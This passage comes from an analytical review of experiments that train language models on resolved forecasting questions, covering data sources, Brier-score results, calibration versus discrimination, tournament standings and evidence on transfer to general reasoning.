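A later experiment shows that the number of questions alone is a poor guide to their value for training. Ye and colleagues repeated the OpenForesight recipe on other news articles, produced another 52,183 questions, and trained GLM-4.5-Air on them. The model's Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the Forecast-Dojo test events but improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX. Training the same model on 1,028 Polymarket events improved both scores, and the gain on FutureX was larger than with the news questions.

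Ye and colleagues think the likely reason is that the OpenForesight recipe supplies a fixed set of articles, so the model gets no practice at searching. After this training, it used its research tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4. Another difference is that the Polymarket training events closely resembled the Forecast-Dojo test events, which also came from Polymarket. The result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of questions from news, but it shows that a better training setup can help more than having 50 times as many questions.

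### FutureWorld, a daily supply of new questions

Han and colleagues use live events instead of archives. Each day their system, FutureWorld, goes through these steps:

1. It collects events due the next day from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions using rules and templates. One question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F.
2. A language model removes questions that nobody could check from public evidence, that are trivial, or that are unsafe to publish.
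3. The system reduces the pool, which averaged 2,047 questions a day over seven days, to 500. It divides the 500 as evenly as possible among subjects, groups similar questions within each subject, and picks one from each group.
4. The model in training makes four attempts at each question. In each attempt it has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability.
5. The next evening, a separate program for each source looks up the outcomes. The reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, and the system updates the model.

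The grouping in step 3 addresses the problem of ten questions about one election. Without it, a single weather forecast could fill the day's set with questions about neighbouring temperature ranges. But the grouping works only within one day, so similar questions can return the next day.

Over five days of observation, the system discarded 35.65% of the questions because it could not find an outcome on time, leaving about 322 questions a day. Outcomes can be missing because a source publishes late or an event is postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues acknowledge that discarding these questions loses useful ones. For their separate benchmark, they wait an extra day, which lets them resolve more. Discarding could also bias the training. If a rocket launch slips by a week, the right answer to "Will it launch tomorrow?" is no, and a system that drops such questions teaches the model to expect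 events to happen on schedule.

Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days on two graphics processors. They tested the original models and all eight daily versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while the Brier score and calibration error fell, and results improved in most subjects. They show these gains in charts but don't state their size in the text.

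All three models also took a five-day test with up to 50 questions a day, including multiple-choice and numerical questions unlike those in training. All three did better than their untrained versions, and sometimes better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. But scores on so few questions vary a lot. GPT-5.4's score on this benchmark ranged from 21.7 to 47.4 out of 100 over four days in May 2026.

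It is also unclear what the models learned. FutureWorld did not block access to prediction markets, so a model could have improved by learning to look up the odds. It could also have learned how often questions from a given template resolve "yes", for instance that questions about a narrow temperature range usually resolve "no". Either would improve forecasts without much reasoning.

The experiment shows that live training can be run, but it is slow. At 322 usable questions a day, FutureWorld would need more than five months to match the size of OpenForesight. Keeping all 2,047 questions each day would cut that to about 40 days if the same share resolved on time, but would include more near-duplicates.

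### Company filings and hospital notes

Dated records include company filings as well as news. Public companies in the United States must describe the risks they face in regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Companies rarely say how likely each risk is, but their later filings often show what happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used these risks and outcomes in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*.

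A language model read each filing's risk section and wrote questions with deadlines, such as whether the technology company Ceva would announce a new or larger share buyback between 8 November 2024 and 30 June 2025. The same model then searched the company's later filings and recorded a "yes" if they disclosed the event had happened. This produced 6,109 questions from 2,820 filings by 1,953 companies, without manual editing or filtering.

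Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,609 of the questions and tested it on the other 500, which came from later filings. Its Brier score improved from 0.238 to 0.198. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.224, better than the original model but worse than the trained one. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 0.199, but 500 questions are too few to tell which of the two forecasts better.

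The trained model scored best on legal and regulatory events, at 0.109, and got slightly worse on revenue and sales. Turtel and colleagues suggest that discrete events are easier to resolve than matters of degree. The labels also depend on what companies choose to report, so a problem a company kept out of its filings would count as a "no".

Hospital notes can also supply both questions and answers. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) took patients' notes from a research database of intensive-care records and split each hospital stay at a random moment. A language model used the earlier notes to write questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or a breathing tube, and used the later notes to answer them.

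Turtel and colleagues produced 6,900 questions from only 702 hospital stays, or about ten per stay. Questions about the same stay are far from independent, because a patient who suddenly deteriorates may need a breathing tube and drugs to raise blood pressure, and may also die. If the correlation between outcomes within a stay were 0.3, the 6,900 questions would carry about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. Turtel and colleagues point out that they could make more questions by adding hospital stays, splitting each stay at more moments, or asking more questions at each split, but only the first of these would add new patients.

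After training on 6,400 of the questions, gpt-oss-120b improved its Brier score on the remaining 500 from 0.199 to 0.145. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.200. The model's discrimination rose from 0.70 to 0.80. GPT-5 scored 0.146, again practically the same as the trained model. Turtel and colleagues kept each patient's questions on one side of the split between training and testing, so the model was not tested on patients it had seen in training. But at ten questions per stay, the test covers only about 50 stays.

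*Future Querying* (2026) also turns patient records into questions about the future, but uses them for supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It argues that questions are a better target than the text of the next medical report, because predicting a report means imitating its writing style as well as predicting the patient's condition.

### How the training sets compare

The table below lists the main forecasting training sets alongside some mathematics and code collections. The 110,000 and 10,000 figures come from Han and colleagues, and the FutureWorld total is an estimate based on its daily averages.

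| Study or collection | Tasks | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting** | | |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | 110,000 | Polymarket |
| Chandak and colleagues, OpenForesight | 52,183 | News, one question per article |
| Mantic | About 10,000 | Past yes-or-no questions |
| Turtel and colleagues, comparison of scoring rules | 7,076 | Resolved questions |
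| Turtel and colleagues, hospital notes | 6,400 | About 650 hospital stays |
| Turtel and colleagues, company filings | 5,609 | SEC filings |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | News |
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | 3,965 | 1,028 Polymarket events |
| Han and colleagues, FutureWorld | About 2,600 | Eight days of live questions |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Polymarket |
| **Mathematics and code** | | |
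| *Golden Goose* | More than 700,000, of which over 450,000 were of useful difficulty | Internet text on mathematics, code and science |
| *MagicBeanStalk* | About 78,000, of which 9,500 were of useful difficulty | Open mathematics problems |
| *Tülu 3* | About 30,000 | Half mathematics, half checkable instructions |

The largest forecasting sets contain about as many tasks as open mathematics collections, but fewer than *Golden Goose*. Most other forecasting sets are about a tenth the size of the largest. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 333,000 questions, counting repeats.

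However, a model will not necessarily learn as much from forecasting questions as from the same number of mathematics problems, because luck affects how events turn out. Forecasting questions also go out of date even if the model never gets better at them, whereas mathematics problems remain usable until the model can solve them reliably, and programs can generate more at any time.

Developers don't have to wait for the outcomes of past events, but they can use only outcomes from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Ye and colleagues list GPT-5.4's cutoff as 31 August 2025. Every question in OpenForesight had resolved by then, so the whole set is too old for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol has a cutoff of 16 February 2026, so only the last two weeks of Forecast-Dojo's training period are recent enough for it. By early October 2026, less than eight months of events were usable for that model. At OpenForesight's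 rate, the same five outlets would have produced about 25,000 questions in that time, none of them asked a year ahead. Private records may be an exception. The hospital database dates from 2016 or earlier, but its outcomes should not be in a model's training data because only approved researchers can use it. Old records of this kind could supply long-range questions without any wait, if developers can get permission to use them.

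## What training on resolved questions has improved in forecasting

Most experiments that train language models on resolved questions report better forecasts afterwards. But many of the models forecast poorly before training, and some did no better than answering 50% to every question. Much of the improvement comes from stating more sensible probabilities, which takes less skill than working out which events will happen.

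### The main experiments

Five experiments provide most of the evidence. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest. Turtel and colleagues followed it with *Future-as-Label*, and the forecasting company Mantic described its own training in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. In the two newest experiments, one by Afifi and colleagues and one by Ye and colleagues, the model searched for its own evidence during training.

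| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Evidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | News headlines | Brier |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated from news | News articles | Log |
| Mantic, in Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Research prepared in advance | Brier |
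| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | The model's own web searches | Brier |
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates each | The model's own searches of a news archive | Brier |

The results are easier to judge against what a forecaster could score without any skill. Saying 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. Always stating the base rate *b* gives *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 if half the questions resolve "yes" but only 0.16 if a fifth do.

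| Test questions | Before training | After training | Trivial forecast | Stronger comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.151 (market price) |
| *Future-as-Label*, 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| *Future-as-Label*, 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |
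| Mantic, Metaculus tournament (points, higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 (always 18.8%) | Just under 45.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Afifi and colleagues, 265 from Polymarket | Above 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.189 (market price) |
| AlphaBet, 230 Forecast-Dojo events | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 (equal probabilities) | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| AlphaBet, 343 FutureX events | 0.612 | 0.528 | 0.680 (equal probabilities) | 0.497 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

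All rows except Mantic's give Brier scores, where lower is better. The AlphaBet scores run from 0 to 2.

### What the scores mean beside trivial forecasts

In the oldest experiment, the score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question. A second trained model, apparently making only one forecast per question, scored 0.192, so combining forecasts probably explains little of the gain. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored worse, at 0.202, though only the combined forecasts beat it by a statistically significant margin. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap in score between the original model and the market price.

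Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share on every test question, on whichever side was underpriced according to their model's forecast. Trading on the combined forecasts earned $52 on an outlay of $433, and trading on o1's forecasts earned $39. Nearly all the trained model's profit came from questions with a market price between 40 and 60 cents. This suggests that the model's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect, even though the market was more accurate overall. But the simulation assumed that a buyer could always buy at one cent above the last quoted price, which may not be true of thinly traded questions.

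*Future-as-Label* reports the largest improvement on questions written by people, but it started from a weak model. Before training, the model's Brier score on the Metaculus questions was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Its log score was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 from the same constant forecast. After training, the model beat Qwen3-235B, which is from the same family and has seven times as many parameters.

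The paper doesn't compare the trained model with the base rate. If fewer than about 23% of the 293 questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who knew that share and always stated it would have beaten the model. The share could easily be that low, because Thinking Machines reports that 18.8% of similar questions in an early 2025 Metaculus tournament resolved "yes". A constant forecast at that rate would have a Brier score of 0.153. The studies of company filings and hospital notes are more informative, since both trained models clearly beat the base rate.

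Mantic did include such a comparison. It used Metaculus's baseline score, which depends on the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0, and one who is always certain of the right answer scores 100. Always saying 18.8%, the share from the earlier tournament, scores 22.3, the same as giving the actual outcome a 58% probability on every question. The untrained model scored 38.6, equivalent to 65% on every question, and the trained model scored 45.8, equivalent to 69%. The untrained model therefore already had about 70% of the trained model's lead over the constant forecast.

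Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but the test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025. Some training questions therefore came after the test questions, and the model could have learned facts from them that no forecaster had at the time. This would favour it over the general models it narrowly beat, which had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament began.

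Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat every leading model they tested. Its score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, and the other three models scored between 0.273 and 0.286. But all five did worse than a forecaster who always said 50%. The questions were hard, since the researchers had kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, but the market still did better than the models, scoring 0.189.

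The lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is also too small to be good evidence that the trained model forecasts better. If the two models' scores on a question typically differed by 0.2, the average difference over 265 questions would have a standard error of about 0.012, six times the lead. The difference in cost is clearer, at about 1 cent per question for the trained model and 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.5, with forecasts of about the same quality.

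The trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was wider, at 0.007, on 104 questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%. Afifi and colleagues attribute this to training on questions that nobody has settled, but it may have a simpler explanation. If the true probabilities on such questions are close to 50%, a model that avoids extreme forecasts will score better than one that doesn't, even if neither has useful information. The trained model scored 0.274 on these questions and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.281, so both again did worse than they would have by always forecasting 50%.

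AlphaBet has the most convincing gain of the five. On the Forecast-Dojo events, the model beat a forecaster who gave every answer the same probability by 0.040 before training and by 0.145 after, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The trained model also scored close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model.

The market still forecast much better than the trained model. Going by average log scores, it gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the trained model did, and about 2.1 times as much as the untrained one. Ye and colleagues also tested BLF, a harness program that guides the untrained model through its research and forecast without changing its weights. BLF improved the Forecast-Dojo score from 0.731 to 0.671, about as much as training with one forecast date per event, which reached 0.668. Only training with several dates per event did clearly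 better than BLF on Forecast-Dojo, but both kinds of training beat it on FutureX.

### How much of the gain is calibration

A model can improve its Brier score by correcting its probabilities without getting any better at telling which events will happen. Suppose a model gives a group of events an average chance of 70% but only half of them happen. Lowering every forecast in the group by 20 percentage points, which requires no understanding of the events, would cut the group's average Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04.

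The expected calibration error (ECE) makes it possible to estimate how much a model could gain in this way. If band *k* contains a share *w*(*k*) of the forecasts and has a gap *g*(*k*) between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, then:

possible saving = Σ *w*(*k*) · *g*(*k*)² ≥ (Σ *w*(*k*) · |*g*(*k*)|)² = ECE²

The part of the Brier score that comes from poor calibration is therefore at least as large as the squared calibration error. The table shows this minimum for the untrained models in the two experiments by Turtel and colleagues.

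| Test questions | Total gain in Brier score | ECE before training | ECE² | ECE² as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus | 0.068 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 70% |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated | 0.045 | 0.173 | 0.030 | 66% |
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Polymarket | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.008 | 32% |

Correcting the untrained model's probabilities could have achieved about 70% of the improvement that *Future-as-Label* reports on Metaculus questions. A developer could attempt this correction with little compute by fitting a simple curve to the model's past forecasts and their outcomes. The paper compares its trained model with a larger one and with the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model, but not with an untrained model corrected this way.

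These percentages are rough. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a band, which makes calibration look better than it is, and a different set of bands would give a different result. With 293 questions in ten bands, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average gap of up to about 0.06. That is well below the untrained model's 0.218, but a correction fitted to these same questions would partly fit chance variation and would work less well on new ones.

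The trained model was still miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.104, so the bound also doesn't show that calibration accounts for 70% of what training changed. Subtracting each model's squared calibration error from its Brier score leaves 0.200 before training and 0.168 after. The difference suggests that discrimination improved too, although the true calibration errors could be larger than the minimum values subtracted here.

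The comparison of scoring rules and the hospital study give better evidence, because both measured discrimination directly and it rose in both. Some of the improvement could come from learning how often each kind of event happens, for example that few patients need dialysis, rather than from reading individual cases more carefully.

The answer AlphaBet rated most likely was right for 50.5% of Forecast-Dojo forecasts, up from 41.6% before training. Less extreme forecasts can't explain this gain, because making a forecast less extreme doesn't change which answer is rated most likely.

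### Better searches and better use of evidence

Ye and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the quality of the model's searches from the quality of its forecasts. They saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found for each Forecast-Dojo question. Then they gave each set of articles to several models that could not search for more, and also asked those models to forecast with no articles at all. These are the resulting Brier scores:

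| Model making the forecast | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by the trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model did better with the articles the trained model found. Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra had no part in the training, so the articles must have been more useful in general, not just to the model that chose them. But the benefit was small, between 0.011 and 0.016.

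Most of the gain came from the trained model making better predictions from the same articles, where it scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model. Without articles it was still 0.035 better, so more than half of that advantage did not depend on them. The untrained model scored 0.801 without articles, which is worse than the 0.771 from assigning every answer the same probability. Training probably taught the model to be less confident when it knew little, and perhaps how often certain kinds of events happen.

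The remaining gain of about 0.025 appears only when the model has evidence to read. Ye and colleagues suggest that the trained model makes better use of the same articles. This part of the gain most resembles better reasoning, and it is about a third of the total difference of 0.074 between the untrained and trained models when each uses its own articles.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, where training could not affect the searches. Their system, EvoForesight, collects and stores evidence while a question is open, then trains the forecasting model on it once the outcome is known. For both models they tested, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by only 1.3 percentage points. It improved numerical forecasts much more, on a score that favours narrow ranges as long as they contain the actual value. Training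 mostly taught the models to express uncertainty better.

### More answers, fewer searches and copied prices

Some apparent gains in forecasting during training come mainly from better habits, such as submitting an answer more reliably. The model used by Afifi and colleagues submitted a forecast on only 79% of questions before training and on nearly all of them afterwards. A missing forecast earned a reward of 0.55, while a forecast of 50% always earned 0.75. The model could have raised its average reward by about 0.04 just by answering 50% whenever it would otherwise have submitted nothing.

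Answering more questions makes the model more useful, but it does not improve the test score, because a missing forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as an answer of 50%. It does affect the calibration results, because the researchers measured calibration only on submitted forecasts. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, but the two figures cover different sets of questions.

The model also searched less, with attempts falling from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, because the model stopped repeating searches that returned nothing and reasoned more from the information it had. That is plausible, but the task's limits also encouraged fewer searches. The model was allowed at most three successful searches and ten turns, and it lost reward if it ran out of turns without making a forecast, so searching less may simply have been a safer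 way to finish.

With search switched off and the market price hidden, training still reduced the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to be a general correction to the model's probabilities that doesn't depend on research.

Showing models the market price can hide these differences, because their forecasts move towards it. With the price visible, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Seeing the price improved the 35-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.04 both before and after training.

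Levy trained models to match market prices and scored them against those prices too. He used the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, each with a short summary of recent news, and calculated the log score with the market price in place of the outcome. Always forecasting 50% would score −0.69. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger general model, scored −0.62. The small model ended up closer to market prices than Claude, but this doesn't show that it predicted events better, because the test never used the outcomes.

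### Why several runs stopped improving

Mantic's model gained about seven points and then stopped improving, although training continued. Levy saw the same plateau with models of different sizes. His models with 3 and 7 billion parameters started well ahead of the one with 1.5 billion but finished at about the same level (−0.31 and −0.41).

One explanation is that the models were limited by the information they were given. Both developers prepared the background research before training, so the models could not learn to find facts missing from their prompts. In a later paper, cited by Afifi and colleagues, Mantic accepts this limit and proposes making search part of the training.

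Levy reached the same conclusion because a larger model did not score higher after training. He also found that even fully trained models relied on false summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already resolved "yes", and the model forecast 100% when the market price was below 1%. When he supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small trained models, which suggests that the short summaries had limited its performance.

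However, Levy's models of all sizes may have levelled off partly because they were approaching the maximum score, which is below zero even for a model that copies every price exactly. If the price is 90%, for example, a perfect match earns −0.33. He also made only two runs per size, and the 7-billion-parameter model's results varied widely.

Mantic's comparison supports the information explanation more directly. Without prepared research, its model gained only about three points from training and never reached the 38.6 points that the untrained model scored with research. But the model without research also lacked the tools for building a forecast from several scenarios, each with its own probability and timing, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to research.

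In the AlphaBet results, having evidence mattered much more than learning to search better. The trained model's score improved from 0.765 without articles to 0.628 with them, while learning to search better has so far brought a gain of only about 0.014. If fixed research were the main obstacle, a model that learned to do its own research should have gained more. The small gain may be partly due to the search tool, which covers only a news archive.

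Gains could also level off because outcomes depend partly on chance. A few thousand outcomes mostly correct large errors, so a model trained on them would improve quickly at first and then plateau, even with perfect research. Chen and colleagues report shrinking gains from fine-tuning a model on its own successful forecasts. Its Brier score improved from 0.651 to 0.636 after a first round with 600 examples, then to 0.630 after a second with 1,000. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the gains were running out.

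One independent developer trained DeepSeek V3.1 with rewards based on real outcomes, and reports that its forecasts kept improving when it could use a wider range of search and data tools during training. The training cost several thousand dollars, and the model eventually outscored much larger commercial models on 100 resolved questions from a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament. But the developer changed both the tools and the training questions, so the results don't show which change helped. A test of 100 questions is also small, particularly for comparing many versions of one model.

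Researchers could settle this by training two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with fixed research and one with its own searches, and then testing both with the same evidence and tools. If both levelled off at the same point, the limit would probably be the number of outcomes or the model itself.

### Where trained models stand in late 2026

Tests on past questions can leak answers, and researchers can keep adjusting a system until it does well on them. Live tournaments avoid leaks and limit this kind of tuning. By late 2026, the best AI systems in these tournaments performed about as well as very good human forecasters, but few of the results isolate the effect of training on resolved questions.

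Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, compared with 11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

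The summer difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). However, the *p*-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could truly have been ahead by around six points. The result also applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.1 points.

AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. Mantic came second, ahead of every human, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). With hundreds of entrants, luck affects who finishes at the top, and the field differed from Metaculus's team of professionals.

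Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, also suggest that AI forecasting has improved. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One system, developed by Cassi, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. But Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* notes that the organisers last surveyed the superforecasters in 2024, on different questions. The comparison therefore depends on adjusting for how hard each set was.

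Foresight-v3, built by Lightning Rod, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, was among the systems whose performance on the benchmark was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', although the superforecaster median still ranked first. If the company trained Foresight-v3 in a similar way, the result would be one of the best signs that the method works on new questions, but the company has an obvious interest in presenting it that way.

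Most of the other leading systems rely on methods other than training on resolved questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical AI superforecaster as a leading general model with a program that guides it through a long research process. Hindustan Times adds that developers combine models from different companies, and that Mantic supplies data from behind paywalls. Because Mantic uses this data and, according to CNA, specialises other laboratories' models, its success in the Cup is not clear evidence that its reinforcement learning improves forecasts.

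Mantic's earlier experiment suggests that a trained model can be useful within such a system. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was about as accurate as the others but made different mistakes, and averaging helps most when mistakes differ. But Mantic seems to have chosen the combination using the test questions, so it might do less well on new ones.

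EvoForesight ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, a live benchmark for forecasting events in the coming week, but it combines training with other methods. It uses separate teams of agents for searching and forecasting, and a growing library of written advice based on its past attempts. In a separate test, this advice alone improved the Brier score from 0.135 to 0.122 without any change to the model's weights.

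A small but more direct live test gave mixed results. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* describes a bot that competed in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. The bot was built on OpenAI's o4-mini and used reinforcement learning and several cooperating agents. It did worse overall than a simpler bot. On yes-or-no questions it scored −0.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the simpler bot and 0 for random guessing, but it did better on numerical questions, scoring 14.6 to the simpler bot's 9.3.

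In the AlphaBet experiment with fixed articles, GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer general model with no special training in forecasting, did slightly better than the trained model. Training on resolved questions may still be worthwhile for making a cheap model competitive or for improving a leading model further, though none of these five experiments tested the latter.

Three experiments compared trained models with market prices, and none found that the models forecast better than the market. Some AI forecasters have still made money by betting. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a company, earned 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi by betting only where its system disagreed with the price. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what AI forecasters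 usually earn. People who lose money this way also have less reason to publicise it.

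## Whether the gains extend to reasoning in general

The fifth premise is that a model trained on resolved questions learns to reason better in general, and not only to forecast. Researchers call such a spread of skill transfer, but they use the word for improvements of very different kinds:

- better forecasts on questions the model has not seen
- better calibration on tasks other than forecasting
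- more correct answers on other reasoning tasks

Only an increase in correct answers would support the premise that the gains extend to reasoning in general, because a model can become better calibrated on science questions, as on forecasts, just by lowering its confidence.

### How far the skill spreads within forecasting

Forecasting skill transfers unevenly even between different kinds of forecasting questions. Chandak and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 resolved questions each. One copy trained on open-ended questions written from *Forbes* articles, one on yes-or-no questions from Manifold, and one on an equal mix of the two. They tested the copies on 207 open-ended questions from *The Guardian*. Higher scores are better, and a model that always reports zero confidence scores 0.

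| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no | 0.004 |
| Half of each | 0.065 |
| Open-ended | 0.086 |

Training on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones, and training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A skill that hardly carries over between question formats seems unlikely to carry over to law or chemistry. But the Manifold questions went back five years, so the model's earlier training data may already have included many of the outcomes, leaving it little to learn from them.

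A model can also get better at new forecasting questions without any outcome rewards. In a test of Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate the searches and forecasts of a much larger one. On 230 later events, its Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 2) improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and the share of its top answers that were right rose from 34.8% to 42.8%. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771 on what appear to be the same events, which is better than the original model and only slightly worse than the trained one. Progress on new questions therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned from outcomes, let alone that it reasons better in other areas.

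### What OpenForecaster's tests measured

The tests that reach furthest beyond forecasting were run on OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model. Chandak and colleagues trained it on their full OpenForesight collection and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each prompt contained up to five short passages from news articles published at least a month before the question resolved. The model made eight attempts at each question and went through the whole collection five times, which took about 1,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors.

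For open-ended questions, the reward was the scoring rule for open-ended forecasts plus one point for every correct answer, whatever its stated confidence. The extra point encourages the model to keep looking for answers to hard questions, because under the scoring rule alone a correct answer given with 10% confidence earns only 0.19. A version trained with the scoring rule alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with 4% under the combined reward. A version rewarded only for correct answers became badly overconfident.

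The table shows what Chandak and colleagues tested and what they claim improved.

| Test | Subject | Correct answers | Calibration or other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 open-ended questions, May to August 2025 | Forecasting | Improved | Improved |
| 86 FutureX questions | Forecasting | Improved | Improved |
| 449 Metaculus questions | Forecasting | Improved | Improved |
| Questions resolving up to 2028 | Logical consistency of forecasts | Unknown until they resolve | Fewer contradictions overall |
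| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | No gain claimed | Calibration improved |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | No gain claimed | Calibration improved |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | No gain claimed | Calibration improved |

Forecasting accuracy on the *Guardian* questions, averaged over question types, rose from about 36% to 43%. The gains were largest on world news and absent in sport. The main test used different news outlets from those in training, so the model had learned more than patterns specific to the training outlets.

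Some of the improvement came only from lower confidence. In one example, the model had to predict which country would face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025. The correct answer was India, which the model never gave. Before training, it predicted South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and later it gave a wrong answer with 30% confidence. Its score still rose from −0.72 to −0.09.

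Chandak and colleagues claim only that gains in calibration transfer to SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They chart accuracy on these tests in an appendix, but do not conclude that it improves in general. Because these are the only tests of ordinary knowledge and reasoning, OpenForecaster offers no clear support for the fifth premise.

Chandak and colleagues reported in an early abstract that the training reduced hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) on SimpleQA. Their later paper explains that better calibration can help because a developer can replace any answer with a stated confidence below 10% with "I do not know". Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them correctly, and 600 of its answers have a confidence below 10%, including 30 of the correct ones. Replacing those 600 would cut the number of false answers from 900 to 330 and the number of correct ones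 from 100 to 70, without adding to the model's knowledge.

### Logical consistency of long-range forecasts

The consistency test comes closer to reasoning, because it checks whether a model's forecasts contradict each other. For example, if a model gives a 30% chance that a law will pass by 2028, it should give a 70% chance that it won't. Researchers can spot a contradiction without waiting until 2028. Paleka and other researchers had devised ten such checks and two ways to measure violations. One is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts. The other compares the contradictions with those that random noise would cause in an otherwise consistent forecaster.

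The results conflict. The main text of the paper and the project page by Chandak and colleagues both report that training reduced violations by 44% on the first measure and 19% on the second, but a table in the paper's appendix gives reductions of 15% and 4%. In that table, contradictions between an event and its opposite became 46% worse on the first measure and 37% worse on the second, while the project page shows them improving. Neither source explains the difference.

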